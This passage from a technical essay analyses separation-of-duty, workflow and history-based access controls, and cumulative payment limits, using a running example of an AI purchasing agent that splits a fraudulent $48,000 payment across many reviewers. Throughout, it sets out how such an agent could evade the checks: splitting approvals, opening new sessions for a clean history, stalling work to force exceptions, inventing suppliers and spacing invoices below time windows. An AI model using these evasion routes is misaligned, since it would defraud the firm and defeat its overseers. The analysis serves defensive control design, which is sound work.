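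In the tightened system, the agent proposes the same five steps for the fictitious supplier, and the two people who can approve each step do so. These steps change the supplier list, the orders and eventually the firm's bank balance, but not anyone's permissions. So the policy that held before step 1 still holds after every step, including the one that sends out $48,000.

At least ten people took part, as the proof had shown they would. Each used a permission the firm had meant them to have, for the kind of request it was meant for. Unlike Bob, none of them changed jobs, so clearing unfinished tasks before a transfer would not have helped either.

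The policy also doesn't account for the size of the fraud, because a person either has a permission or doesn't. Someone who can approve a payment of $9,600 once can do it five times with the same permission. Zhou and Zhang (2026) describe a small version of this problem in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*. A user authorizes an agent to buy one item, and the agent delegates the job to two purchasing agents, each allowed to buy one. They buy two items in total, although each stays within its own limit.

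Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) count participants in much the same way in *AuthorityLens*, which measures existing coding agents. They worked out the smallest group that could bring about each of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the agent's workspace. In OpenAI's Codex, 279 of the 597 achievable outcomes needed two participants when the user had to approve requests, and none did when the agent had full access. In the default mode of Google's Gemini CLI, adding a language model as a reviewer raised the average from 1.857 participants per outcome to 2.837, without involving any more people. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they count each reviewer "regardless of its independence or diligence".

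A firm might try choosing its reviewers more carefully. Li and Wang (2006), in *Beyond Separation of Duty*, observe that separation-of-duty policies specify how many users a task requires but not what qualifications they need. Requiring an accountant among the ten would probably help if the accountant saw the whole purchase, but much less if the accountant received only the form with the bank details.

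Static separation is therefore worth keeping as a limit on what an agent can do alone or with a few accomplices, but it gives no protection against splitting, even at the largest possible $k$. Raising $k$ may even do harm if the firm gets there by cutting the task into smaller approvals. Suppose the firm replaced its ten approvals with a single permission to approve the complete purchase, and gave that permission to one reviewer. The policy would shrink to

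$$\mathrm{ssod}\langle\{\text{propose},\ \text{approve the complete purchase}\},\,2\rangle.$$

It would need two users instead of 11, and one corrupt reviewer could defeat it, but that reviewer would see the whole purchase before deciding whether to refuse. Which arrangement is safer depends on what each approval covers. The definition treats that as an internal detail of the permission, so a policy check does not examine it.

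## Dynamic separation: different people for different steps

Static separation also stops employees from covering for one another. *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (Nash and Poland, 1990) describes a purchasing department where clerks record invoices, purchasing officers verify them and supervisors authorize payment. If the firm limits each job to its own step, an officer with nothing to do can't help with a backlog of unrecorded invoices, and a supervisor can't verify an unusually complicated one. Real offices allow both, but according to Nash and Poland, an officer never verifies an invoice that the same officer recorded.

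Dynamic separation allows this flexibility because it applies only while the work is under way. All ten reviewers in the purchasing example can have permission to approve any of the five steps, and the software checks at each request who may still approve. Simon and Zurko describe three versions, called simple dynamic, operational and object-based separation. All three are less general than history-based separation, which can use the whole record of who did what.

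### Two roles, but never at once

Under simple dynamic separation, one person may belong to two restricted roles but may not use both at the same time. In Simon and Zurko's example, someone who is both a bank teller and an auditor may act as a teller only while the auditor role is switched off. Software usually applies the rule to a session, meaning a stretch of work under one login. The American standard for role-based access control calls this "dynamic separation of duty". As Li, Byun and Bertino explain in *A Critique of the ANSI Standard on Role Based Access Control*, a constraint consists of a set of roles $R$ and a number $n$, and every session $s$ must satisfy

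$$|\mathrm{roles}(s)\cap R|<n,$$

where $\mathrm{roles}(s)$ is the set of roles active in that session.

A user can get around a limit on combining roles in one session by using two sessions. Li and colleagues describe a user who activates one role, does part of a sensitive task, ends the session, and then finishes the task alone in a new session with the other role. They also make the more basic point that each session belongs to one user, so a task that needs several people must run over several sessions anyway, and a limit inside each session can't control how many people take part.

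They conclude that the constraint serves a different principle, least privilege, under which people and programs work with no more permissions than the job requires. This is also the reason given in the standard. Ninghui Li writes in his Purdue University lecture slides that such constraints "have nothing to do with Separation of Duty". Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu, who originally proposed the standard, replied to the critique in *RBAC Standard Rationale* (2007) and also defended sessions on grounds of least privilege. Their one concern about separation of duty was that systems with only one active role at a time could lead people to keep several accounts.

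Switching roles off can still limit damage. Simon and Zurko worried that a Trojan horse, a malicious program hidden in ordinary software, could approve its author's order without the approver's knowledge. Their system could require the user to confirm every approval, or to confirm when the approver role first became active. The same precaution makes sense for an AI assistant that works under a reviewer's login.

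In the purchasing example, however, the same two reviewers could approve all five steps by changing roles between requests. The agent could also send the requests to ten different people. Simple dynamic separation permits either, so it neither makes a conspiracy harder nor ensures that anyone sees the whole purchase.

### Nobody performs every action

Operational separation lets one person hold several restricted roles, as long as those roles together do not include every action in a business task. Simon and Zurko classify this as dynamic, but an administrator can check it before any work begins. For a single task, it amounts to the static policy with $k=2$.

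If every reviewer lacks permission for at least one of the five steps, two reviewers can no longer approve the whole purchase, but three can. For example, Dana might approve steps 1 to 4, Erik steps 1, 2, 3 and 5, and Farah steps 4 and 5. Dana and Erik would each review most of the purchase and might well notice something odd. But the rule doesn't require this arrangement, and the agent could still use ten reviewers.

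The rule would do more if the firm applied it to the agent. This agent proposes all five steps, so it breaks the rule if proposing counts as an action. The firm could comply by dividing the proposals between two agents. That might help if the agents drew on separate information, but one forged email could mislead both.

Simon and Zurko complain that operational separation is too strict for ordinary work. It prevents an employee from creating one order and approving a colleague's, even though nobody would be approving their own work.

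### Never the same item twice

Nash and Poland proposed object-based separation to allow exactly that. A user may perform a transaction on an item if the user has authorization for that type of transaction and has performed no other transaction on the item. If $H(x)$ is the set of people who have already acted on item $x$, an authorized person $u$ may act on it only if

$$u\notin H(x).$$

A purchasing officer who enters one invoice may therefore verify any invoice except that one.

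The software needs only a short record to enforce this. Nash and Poland suggested giving each item a label with a space for every type of transaction. When somebody verifies an invoice, the software writes their user ID in the verification space, then refuses any other transaction by that user on the invoice. If a later change to the data invalidates the verification, the software can clear the space and require a new verification.

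Nash and Poland also planned for absences such as lunch breaks, when the only person present who can authorize payments may already have verified the invoice. They expected staff to borrow passwords if the rules left them stuck, so they let another authorized colleague redo the verification and take over responsibility for it, much as a colleague might replace a crossed-out signature on a paper form. The person who first verified the invoice can then authorize the payment. As a side effect, one person can see two steps, although the label records only one of them.

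With the portable security device that Nash and Poland studied, the Racal-Guardata RGL250, by contrast, a clerk typed in a payment instruction, and an officer from each of the two groups could read the details on its small screen before approving them. The device then calculated an eight-digit code that let the recipient check where the instruction came from and whether anyone had altered it. Clerks did not log in, because the officers were accountable for checking what the clerks had typed. Several thousand of these devices were in use, and auditors accepted them, although they broke some of Clark and Wilson's rules. Nash and Poland used the device to argue that commercial security did not always fit academic models.

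The division into groups was a static control, but both officers approved the same complete payment. If a clerk entered five $9,600 payments in one day and each group had no more than two officers on duty, at least one officer would approve three or more of them. That officer might notice the repeated amounts, but perhaps not that the supplier was fictitious.

### Ten reviewers, one step each

Object-based separation spreads the purchasing example much more thinly. Suppose the firm treats the supplier's file, including the bank details, orders, receipt and payments, as one item, and counts each approval as an action on it. If reviewer $u$ gives $a_u$ of the purchase's ten approvals, then

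$$\sum_{u=1}^{10}a_u=10\qquad\text{and}\qquad a_u\le 1,$$

so every reviewer gives exactly one. All ten take part, and nobody approves two steps.

The strictest static policy produced the same pattern by giving each reviewer a single permission. Dynamic separation produces it even though every reviewer has permission to approve every step, and the agent doesn't have to arrange it. If the agent sent the receipt to someone who had approved the supplier, the software would reject that person's approval.

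That person might have noticed a problem. A reviewer who approved a new supplier on Monday and saw a receipt for $48,000 of its goods on Wednesday might wonder how the supplier had delivered so quickly. Five steps give ten possible pairs to compare. If the same two reviewers approve everything, each can make all ten comparisons from the requests in front of them, whereas under object-based separation nobody can make any. Some reviewers would miss the warning signs even if they could compare the steps.

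Requiring different people for different steps hinders a dishonest insider, but it also disperses the knowledge someone would need to notice a split task. If an agent recruits nobody, adding reviewers only leaves each person with a smaller part of the purchase.

More generally, if nobody may approve more than $m$ of the five steps, the purchase needs at least $\lceil 10/m\rceil$ reviewers ($10/m$, rounded up). With a smaller $m$, an insider must corrupt more people, but each reviewer can approve less of the purchase.

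| Rule | Fewest reviewers who can approve the purchase | Most steps one reviewer can approve |
|---|---|---|
| Simple dynamic | 2 | 5 |
| Operational | 3 | 4 |
| Object-based, with one supplier file | 10 | 1 |

The last row depends on what the firm counts as an item. If it treated the supplier record, bank details, orders, receipt and payments as five separate items, the same two reviewers could approve all five steps without acting twice on any item. Botha and Eloff, in *Separation of duties for access control enforcement in workflow environments*, instead apply the exclusion to one run of a business process. In their example, a manager who prepared a requisition may not approve the resulting order but may approve an order in another run. If an agent entered each invoice as a new run, the exclusion would not carry over from one invoice to the next.

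Object-based separation also restricts only who may act, so everyone may still read the file. The firm could show all ten reviewers the complete file and still require ten different people, which might remove much of the harm. But the rule doesn't require the firm to share the file, and a reviewer who is accountable for one form has little reason to study the other four. Used alone, object-based separation protects best against a few corrupt reviewers, but it also most helps an agent that splits the task.

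### Keeping the same person on several steps

Binding of duty, the opposite requirement, means that the same person must perform two or more specified steps. Researchers usually study it in workflows, which are business processes with rules about the order of steps and who may perform them. *A Reference Monitor for Workflow Systems with Constrained Task Execution* (Crampton, 2005) gives an example in which whoever creates a purchase order must also sign for the goods, presumably because that person knows what the firm ordered. Somebody else must countersign, and the person who created the order may not create the payment.

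*Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems* (Wang and Li, 2007) describes a similar mixture at a university. One person prepares a grant proposal, a second draws up its budget, a third checks it against regulations, and a fourth, the account manager, reviews the accounts. The account manager must also submit the proposal to the sponsor, so the person who sends it has read it.

Both kinds of constraint concern a plan $\pi$, which assigns a person $\pi(s)$ to each step $s$. Separating steps $s$ and $t$ means requiring $\pi(s)\ne\pi(t)$, and binding them means requiring $\pi(s)=\pi(t)$. Crampton, Gutin and Yeo (2012), in *On the Parameterized Complexity and Kernelization of the Workflow Satisfiability Problem*, generalize both with a counting constraint

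$$(a,b,S).$$

Anyone who performs a step in the set $S$ must perform at least $a$ and at most $b$ of its steps. The upper limit $b$ keeps one person from doing too many steps, and the lower limit $a$ keeps each participant involved.

Let $S$ be the ten approvals in the purchasing example. Object-based separation is then $(1,1,S)$. If the firm instead imposed $(5,5,S)$ and still required two different people at each gate, the same two reviewers would approve every step.

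Two reviewers are easier to corrupt than ten, so the firm might bind only half of the approvals to one person. A lead reviewer could give one approval at every step, while a different colleague gave the other each time. The purchase would then need six people, one of whom would see all five requests. This protects against splitting better than any of the separation rules alone, because the agent cannot keep any step from the lead reviewer.

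A lead reviewer may still not be enough. The reviewer sees forms that the agent prepared, one at a time and perhaps weeks apart, and has to connect them. The agent could also invent five suppliers, and each purchase might then have a different lead reviewer unless the firm bound those purchases together as well.

### When no valid assignment exists

If the firm adds a lead reviewer to object-based separation, no plan can satisfy both rules, because the lead reviewer must act on the supplier's file more than once and object-based separation forbids anyone to do that.

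Other conflicts depend on who is available. *Polynomial Kernels and User Reductions for the Workflow Satisfiability Problem* (2014) gives a small example with three steps:

| Step | Users who may perform it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 1, 4 and 5 |
| 3 | 1 and 6 |

The same person must perform steps 1 and 2, and someone else must perform step 3. Only user 1 can perform both steps 1 and 2, which leaves step 3 to user 6. If user 6 leaves the firm, every step still has somebody authorized to perform it and the constraints don't contradict each other, but no valid plan remains.

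The workflow satisfiability problem is to decide whether a valid plan exists. Wang and Li prove that it is NP-complete. Roughly, this means a computer can quickly check a proposed plan, but no known method quickly finds one in every case. The problem is still NP-complete even if the only constraint is that certain pairs of steps need different people. The proof uses graph coloring, a puzzle in which connected points must have different colors, and turns the points into steps and the colors into people.

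Simple binding constraints are easier. If they are the only constraints, the software can merge the bound steps and look for someone authorized to perform all of them. But the problem becomes hard again if a step must go to someone who performed at least one of several earlier steps, because the software then has to choose which earlier step to bind it to. Crampton's 2005 paper included a method meant to solve the general problem quickly. Wang and Li found that it was incorrect and confirmed the error with Crampton.

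The problem is manageable because most workflows have few steps. Suppose a workflow has $k$ steps and its only constraints require different people. The software can assign any step that at least $k$ people may perform last, because the other steps use at most $k-1$ of those people. It then has to search only among steps with fewer than $k$ candidates. Wang and Li's method takes time proportional to at most $k^{k+1}n$, where $n$ is the size of the whole problem, and Crampton and colleagues later found much faster methods. If the firm also defines its own relationships, such as conflicts of interest between employees, Wang and Li show that a shortcut of this kind probably does not exist.

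Tan, Crampton and Gunter, in *The Consistency of Task-Based Authorization Constraints in Workflow Systems*, point out that a task that needs $k$ different people cannot finish if fewer than $k$ are authorized. In the purchasing example, object-based separation requires ten reviewers and the firm has exactly ten, so one person's vacation blocks every payment to a new supplier. Botha and Eloff treat relatives as one user because relatives are more likely to conspire. Under that rule, if two of the ten reviewers were sisters, the firm would have only nine users for ten approvals, which could block these payments permanently.

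Wang and Li call a workflow statically resilient to $t$ absences if the remaining staff can complete it after any $t$ people drop out before it starts. The firm would need an 11th reviewer, unrelated to the others, to tolerate one absence. Wang and Li also define stronger forms of resilience for people who leave partway through, which matters when a purchase takes several weeks.

Stalled work creates pressure for exceptions. Dos Santos and Ranise (2017) note in *A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems* that enforcing the constraints can make a workflow impossible to complete without violating them. Some researchers have proposed overriding constraints in such cases, while Tan and colleagues prefer to find inconsistent constraints before the work starts.

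An agent that chooses reviewers could stall a task through assignments that each look valid. In Crampton's simplest case, different people must perform two steps, and only one employee is authorized to perform the second. If the agent assigns the first step to that employee, who is authorized to perform both, nobody can perform the second. The agent could then ask for an exception so that an urgent payment can go out.

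Crampton proposes that the gate check three things before accepting someone: whether the person is authorized, whether the constraints still hold, and whether the work can still finish. For the last check, the software keeps the existing assignments and solves the satisfiability problem for the remaining steps. The agent could then no longer use that excuse for an exception. The checks would not stop the payment to the fictitious supplier, because a plan that gives each of the ten reviewers one approval passes all three.

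## History-based separation: past actions decide what is allowed next

A gate that checks whether the remaining work can still be finished needs a record of who took the earlier steps. Object-based separation also needs a record, but only a list of names for each item. History-based separation keeps a fuller record, and a firm can write rules about any part of it.

Simon and Zurko define history-based separation by combining the operational and object-based rules. Restricted roles may share members, and one person's roles may cover every action in a business task, but nobody may perform all of those actions on the same target or collection of targets. An employee could create, approve and pay for orders, but could not do all three for the same order.

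The record behind this rule is a table with three dimensions: principals, actions and targets. Each cell $M(u,a,x)$ contains a 1 if $u$ has performed action $a$ on target $x$, and a 0 otherwise. If $A$ is the set of actions in the task, then for every $u$ and $x$,

$$\{a\in A : M(u,a,x)=1\}\neq A.$$

Before each step, the software checks whether the new entry would complete the set, and refuses the step if it would.

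Suppose the firm in the purchasing example treats a supplier's whole file as one target and the approvals at the five steps as the actions. A reviewer who has approved four steps for the fictitious supplier can't approve the fifth, but may approve it for any other supplier. Three reviewers are still enough to approve the purchase, as under operational separation. If the agent uses all ten reviewers, each has only one recorded approval for this supplier, so the software doesn't block any of them.

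As with operational separation, the rule also restricts the agent if the firm counts the agent's proposals as actions. The agent could then make the first four proposals for this supplier, but somebody else would have to propose the payment.

### Steps in sequence and steps in any order

Some steps have to happen in sequence. Nobody should approve a purchase order before it exists, so Simon and Zurko call creation and approval order-dependent. If an order needs two approvals, it doesn't matter which comes first, so those approvals are order-independent. Their authorization system, Adage, could express both with conditions such as "HasDone" and "NeverDid". Its rules for an order with two approvals are roughly these:

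1. Any member of the creators' team may create an order.
2. A member of the approvers' team may approve it if someone else created it and this approver has not approved it before.
3. Anyone in either team may ship it once two approvers have approved it.

The second rule prevents an approver from making up an order and then approving it. The third lets even the creator ship the goods, because three people have taken part by then.

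In the purchasing example, the five steps are order-dependent and the two approvals at each gate are order-independent. Enforcing the sequence prevents the agent from paying before anyone has approved a receipt. But an approved receipt form satisfies the condition for payment whether or not the goods exist. The agent also fills in every blank on the order, which makes the order properly created by Simon and Zurko's definition.

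Crampton (2003), in *Specifying and Enforcing Constraints in Role-Based Access Control*, leaves the order of steps out of separation rules on the grounds that the business application will enforce it. A finance program, for example, is unlikely to issue a check that nobody has raised. This is reasonable when people work through the application's screens, but an agent that calls the payment system directly might bypass the application. The gate would then have to check the order itself.

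### From constraint to history on a check voucher

Everyone who handles a paper form signs it, so its history stays with it. A database usually stores an item in one place and the log of who changed it in another. In *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, Sandhu (1990) proposed keeping the relevant part of the history with the item, in a "transaction control expression" that lists the steps the item must go through and the role that may perform each one.

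Sandhu's example is a voucher for a check. A clerk prepares the voucher, a supervisor approves it, and a clerk issues the check. Three different people must take these steps. As each person acts, the software replaces the role with that person's name:

| At the start | Tom has prepared it | Dick has approved it | Harry has issued the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| prepare: clerk | prepare: Tom | prepare: Tom | prepare: Tom |
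| approve: supervisor | approve: supervisor | approve: Dick | approve: Dick |
| issue: clerk | issue: clerk | issue: clerk | issue: Harry |

The expression starts as a constraint on future actions and becomes a complete history as those actions are taken. If Tom tries to issue the check after Dick's approval, the software refuses because Tom's name is on the first line. Tom can still issue checks for vouchers that other clerks prepared. A fraud would need two clerks and a supervisor to conspire.

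This works because a voucher is what Sandhu calls a transient object, which goes through a dozen steps at most and then leaves the system. An account is a persistent object, and may receive hundreds of debits and credits before anyone closes it. Requiring a different person for each entry would paralyze an organization with a few dozen clerks, so Sandhu gives accounts only an abbreviated history, which records who opened and closed the account. The debits and credits in between leave the expression unchanged. He argues that controls on the vouchers will mostly be enough, because an account changes only as a side effect of something like a voucher.

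A split purchase exploits this abbreviation. Each of the five invoices is transient and can carry a complete and correct history. The supplier's account is persistent, and its expression records none of the five payments. The account's balance shows that $48,000 has been paid out, but no rule about who may act next uses the balance.

Sandhu wanted some rules to cover related items. For example, Dick should not approve checks for an account he opened, and the software can enforce this because the account's expression contains his name. This rule is still about what one person has done.

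When programs make the decisions, Sandhu preferred to have separate programs prepare, approve and issue a check, and to prevent any one programmer from modifying all three. Others argued that one program could do all three steps, provided its programmer didn't use it in production. The purchasing agent resembles this single-program arrangement, at least on the proposing side, because a forged email that changes the agent's behavior can affect all five proposals.

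Other designs keep even less history. Crampton doubted that a complete record of past actions would scale to large systems and proposed a blacklist for each user instead. When someone raises a check, the software adds "issue this check" to that person's blacklist. Once a colleague issues it, the software can delete the entry, because nobody can issue the same check twice. (The method handles only pairs of steps. With three, completing the first doesn't determine which of the other two to forbid.) The method is efficient, but by the time the firm had paid all five invoices, the software could have deleted every entry about them.

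### The Chinese Wall

Financial firms use another history rule to avoid conflicts of interest. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) describes an analyst who advises companies and learns their secrets. The firm groups its files by company and puts competing companies in the same conflict-of-interest class. A new analyst may open any file. After opening one that belongs to Oil Company A, the analyst may open Oil Company A's other files, or a bank's, but not Oil Company B's.

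Brewer and Nash record who has opened what in a matrix $N$, a two-dimensional relative of Simon and Zurko's table. If file $c$ belongs to company $y_c$ in class $x_c$, user $u$ may open file $r$ only if every file $c$ that $u$ has already opened satisfies

$$x_c\neq x_r\quad\text{or}\quad y_c=y_r.$$

An analyst's own past choices determine which files they may open next, so nobody has to assign clients in advance. The firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest conflict-of-interest class, and even that may be too few if analysts choose freely. For example, if every analyst has opened Oil Company A's files, nobody may open Oil Company B's.

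The user $u$ must be a human being. Brewer and Nash warn against keeping a separate row for each combination of user and program, because an analyst could then open one oil company's files in one program and its competitor's in another. The problem is worse with AI agents. If each session, account or helper agent has its own row, an agent can get an empty history by starting a new one.

Two analysts can also defeat the rule while both obeying it. Suppose one handles Oil Company A and a bank, and copies the oil company's secrets into the bank's files. The other handles Oil Company B and the same bank, and reads them there. Brewer and Nash therefore also forbid anyone to write to one company's files while able to read another company's, unless the firm has disguised the second company's information so that nobody can identify its source. The restriction is severe, because an analyst who has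 opened both the oil company's and the bank's confidential files can write to neither.

Crampton and Sellwood (2018), in *Caching and Auditing in the RPPM Model*, store this history as links in a graph. When a user reads a company's file, the software links the user to that company and adds blocking links from the user to its competitors. Many files therefore count toward one company, and a firm would need similar grouping to catch a split purchase. But every link starts from a user, so ten reviewers would have ten separate sets of links. A Chinese Wall is also meant to keep knowledge separated, so applying one to reviewers would divide the purchase among them even further.

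### What a supervisor could do and what a supervisor did

Standard role-based access control has no place to store these records. Mossakowski, Drouineaud and Sohr, in *A temporal-logic extension of role-based access control covering dynamic separation of duties*, show why this matters with Nash and Poland's invoice example. A supervisor may enter, verify or authorize any invoice, but may take only one of those steps on each invoice. Rules in the standard model can refer to the roles active in a session and the permissions those roles grant. A rule against anyone having permission for two steps on the same invoice would prevent everyone from acting as a supervisor, since that role permits all three.

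The model therefore can't distinguish what a supervisor could do from what the supervisor has done. They argue that dividing the roles more finely doesn't help as long as there are fewer roles than permissions. They add a predicate, $\mathrm{exec}(s,op,obj)$, which is true when session $s$ carries out operation $op$ on object $obj$. This makes the object-based rule easy to write. If two sessions belong to the same user and operate on the same object, they must carry out the same operation.

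This first version ignores time, so it can't require verification before authorization. Mossakowski and colleagues therefore add temporal logic, which has operators such as "at some earlier time". A supervisor then has permission to authorize a payment only if somebody has already verified the invoice, so the permission changes as the work proceeds.

Monitors for AI agents have begun to use the same kind of logic. *LEANGUARD* (2026) provides three operators: PREVIOUS, for the preceding relevant event; ONCE, for something that happened earlier; and SINCE, for a condition that has held continuously since some event. A firm could use them to allow a payment only if reviewers had approved a receipt and the bank details had not changed since their approval. Computer-checked proofs establish that the software evaluates such rules correctly for every possible history, but not that the firm has chosen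 the right rule.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) sorts policies by how much a monitor has to remember. Some, such as the finance director's limit on each invoice, need only the current call. Others need data from earlier in the trace, for example to check where a payee's details came from. Some of these also limit how far back an earlier event can be and still count. This kind of monitoring can't check policies that depend on the meaning of free text. A rule that the firm must need what an order describes seems to be one such policy.

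### Whose history to add up

The records that Sandhu, Brewer and Nash, and Simon and Zurko designed track what each person has already done. A firm can use them to catch an insider who tries to take two steps that two different people should take. To catch an agent splitting a task among approvers, the firm needs to track what each supplier, agent or task has already received. If it groups its records only by person, it may miss the fraud even when it has recorded every relevant fact.

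The thing by which a firm groups past actions is the history key. Suppose each payment $e$ has an amount, a time $t_e$ and a key value $\kappa(e)$, such as the supplier's name. The total for key value $k$ over the last $W$ days is

$$T_k(t)=\sum_{\substack{e:\ \kappa(e)=k\\ t-W<t_e\le t}}\mathrm{amount}(e).$$

A cumulative limit holds any payment that would bring this total to $10,000 or more and refers it to the finance director. We assume for now that the window is long enough to include all five invoices and that the software counts each payment when it comes up for release.

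For the fictitious supplier, the total is $9,600 after the first invoice. The second would bring it to $19,200, so the software holds it. The other keys give different results:

| History key | What the record contains | Largest total from the scheme | Where a $10,000 limit stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer, if the same two people release all five payments | Five payments for each of the two | $48,000 | Second invoice |
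| Reviewer, if a different pair releases each payment | One payment for each of the ten | $9,600 | Nowhere |
| Invoice | One payment for each invoice | $9,600 | Nowhere |
| Supplier | Five payments for one supplier | $48,000 | Second invoice |
| Proposing agent | Five payments, plus everything else the agent has paid | $48,000 | Second invoice at the latest |

The reviewer key has two rows because the result depends on whether the agent submits the payments together or separately. In the example, the five payments go through step 5 together, so the two reviewers who release them each reach a total of $48,000. If the agent submitted the payments separately, it could send them to five different pairs of reviewers, and nobody's total would exceed $9,600.

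Keying the history on the invoice is useless here because the agent decides how many invoices to write. Keying on the supplier works. Keying on the agent also reveals the sum in principle, but this agent handles all of the firm's suppliers. If it pays out $2 million a month, the fraud adds only 2.4% to its total, and a $10,000 limit would have stopped its ordinary work long before the first fraudulent invoice.

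An agent can escape any running total by starting a new one, so a good history key has values that are hard to replace. The agent can easily start a new invoice, and it can switch to a new reviewer until it has used all ten. Setting up a new supplier and getting it paid takes ten approvals. The agent can't give itself a new identity if the firm issues identities and, as Brewer and Nash's warning suggests, groups all of the agent's sessions and helpers under one.

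The task would be the most natural key, since the firm wants to limit what one task can do, but a monitor needs a way to identify where a task begins and ends. Treating each run of the agent as a task fails if the agent handles each invoice in a separate run. Grouping purchases by need, as in procurement, still relies on the agent to describe the need.

### Five invoices for the same amount

A cumulative limit is simple to state, but the exact wording matters. Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2015), in *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations*, added sums, counts and averages to temporal logic. Their main example is a rule that nobody may withdraw more than $10,000 from a credit card account within 31 days:

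$$\Box\,\forall u.\,\forall s.\ [\mathrm{SUM}_a\,a.\ \blacklozenge_{[0,31)}\,\mathrm{withdraw}(u,a)](s;u)\rightarrow s\le 10000.$$

The box means "always", and the diamond collects the withdrawals from the last 31 days. The formula adds up the amounts $a$ into a total $s$ for each user $u$. The $u$ after the semicolon is the history key. If a firm used the supplier as the key instead and replaced withdrawals with payments, the formula would express the limit from the purchasing example.

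The logic works with sets, which contain each element only once. In an example from Basin and colleagues, Bob withdraws 9 and 3 on one day, then 3 again three days later. The formula gives a total of 12 on both days because it treats the two withdrawals of 3 as the same element. The total rises to 15 only when the formula also records the time of each withdrawal.

The fictitious supplier's five invoices are all for $9,600, so a direct translation of the formula would count them as one payment and never reach the limit. Adding the time would not help if the software released all five at once, as it might when they go through step 5 together, so the firm would have to include the invoice number. This mistake is easy to avoid, but a test with five different amounts would miss it because the total would be right.

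Computing the totals takes little time or memory. Basin and colleagues generated artificial logs in which 500 users each made about five withdrawals a day. Their program checked 2,000 days of logs, or about five million withdrawals, against the 31-day rule in 48 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer, using less than 50 megabytes of memory. A standard database took 1,650 seconds. They did not measure false alarms, which are likely to be a bigger problem for a firm than speed or memory.

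### Regular suppliers

An honest supplier might send a $3,000 invoice every week. With a 31-day window, its fourth invoice would bring the total to $12,000, and every later invoice would also exceed the limit. The finance director would receive 49 of its 52 invoices in a year. If the firm had 40 such suppliers, the director would receive 1,960 of these invoices a year, or about eight every working day, and might well stop reading them closely. The five fraudulent invoices would then be more likely to be approved than the limit suggests.

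The firm can set a different limit for each supplier, and Basin and colleagues show how to write such a rule. The control then depends on whoever sets the limits, and that should not be the agent. Another of their rules caps a user's largest withdrawal in the last week at twice that user's average over the last 91 days. A steady supplier would cause few alarms under a rule like this, but so would the fictitious one, because the largest of its five equal invoices is the same as their average.

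Applying the $10,000 total only to new suppliers, perhaps for their first 90 days, looks more promising. The software would still hold the fictitious supplier's second invoice, while invoices from established suppliers would proceed as before. An agent could get around this by creating the supplier and waiting 90 days, so the firm would probably want some limit afterward too.

### How far back to look

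A limit with a time window restricts the rate of loss but not the total. With a 31-day window, the agent can send one $9,600 invoice every 31 days without reaching the limit, and finish the original scheme on day 124. Over a full year, it can send 12 invoices and collect $115,200, more than twice the original scheme's total. The daily total in the cash-reporting rule has the same gap over a much shorter period.

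With a one-year window, the agent could collect only $9,600 through one fictitious supplier in that time. But a genuine supplier that charges $900 a month would also reach the limit, with its 12th invoice. Removing the window would turn the limit into a lifetime ceiling that almost every long-term supplier would eventually reach. The entries in Brewer and Nash's matrix never expire, but this causes fewer problems because an analyst can keep working for the same client indefinitely.

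A firm can use several windows at once, with a higher limit for each longer period. An agent would then have to stay below every limit. This narrows the gap but causes more alarms, and the firm would need its own payment records to find out how many more.

### Several suppliers

The agent can also invent five suppliers and send one invoice from each. No supplier's total then exceeds $9,600, so the supplier key fails however long the window is. This is more work for the agent and riskier, because five suppliers need 50 approvals instead of ten. Under the earlier illustrative assumption that each reviewer independently refuses a well-made request 1% of the time, all 50 would still go through about 61% of the time, compared with 90% for ten.

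Tracking past payments by bank account would catch the five suppliers if they shared an account. Banks use rules of this type. Salv's *Breakdown of a TM scenario*, a help page for transaction-monitoring software, explains a rule that flags a payment to an account that has received 20,000 in the last 30 days from at least 20 other senders. The 20-sender condition presumably avoids flagging many ordinary accounts, but a firm that sees only its own payments could not use it. The agent could also evade account-based tracking by opening five accounts.

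The firm could instead add up everything the agent pays to suppliers added in the last 90 days. This total would reach $19,200 at the second invoice whether the scheme used one supplier or five, and the agent's ordinary payments to established suppliers would not obscure it. Payments to genuine new suppliers would also count, so the finance director would have to look at most of their early invoices. That might be acceptable to a firm that adds a few suppliers each month, but not to one that adds hundreds.

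These totals also require a complete record. Chadwick, Xu and colleagues point out in *Multi-session Separation of Duties (MSoD) for RBAC* that static separation assumes the system has full control over who receives which role. A cumulative limit similarly assumes that one system tracks every payment. If the agent can also pay by company card, and the card system keeps its own history, each system may record a total below $10,000 even when the combined total is higher.

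### Which history rules survive

History rules about people fail against splitting for the same reason as the simpler dynamic rules, because ten reviewers who have each acted once have unremarkable histories. A history rule with a cumulative limit does better than any constraint considered so far, because it can stop the payments even if every reviewer approves. To apply such a limit, the firm must record amounts as well as actions, and group them by something the agent cannot easily replace. Of the single keys in the table, the supplier works best in this example, but the agent's total across new suppliers is better still.

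Such a limit only works for harms that add up. It would not stop an agent from reading a confidential file and then emailing it to an outsider, or from approving a false receipt so that a single payment can go ahead, because in neither case is there a running total to exceed.

Even when the limit works, it only sends the second invoice to the finance director. If the software forwards that invoice alone, the director sees a bill for $9,600 with a matching order and receipt, much as the reviewers did. If it attaches the supplier's history, the director sees a new company, two nearly simultaneous invoices just under the limit, three more waiting, and a file whose documents all came from the same agent.

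## What has to be seen, and by whom, to stop a forbidden combination

Like every reviewer, the finance director can base a refusal only on what the software displays. This limit leads to a short proof about when a group of reviewers will let a harmful task through.

A trace is the full sequence of actions in one run of a task. Let $v_i(t)$ be everything reviewer $i$ has seen of trace $t$ by the time they must decide, and assume that reviewers never refuse harmless work. Take a harmful trace $h$, and suppose that each reviewer's view of it also fits some harmless trace $g_i$:

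$$v_i(h)=v_i(g_i)\quad\text{for every reviewer } i.$$

1. Reviewer $i$ would approve $g_i$, because it is harmless.
2. Reviewer $i$ sees the same thing in $h$ as in $g_i$, and so approves $h$ too.
3. This applies to every reviewer, so nobody refuses and $h$ goes ahead.

The argument works for any number of reviewers. Adding reviewers helps only if one of them sees something that no harmless trace would produce, because that reviewer can then refuse $h$ without refusing harmless work.

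### When combining the views helps

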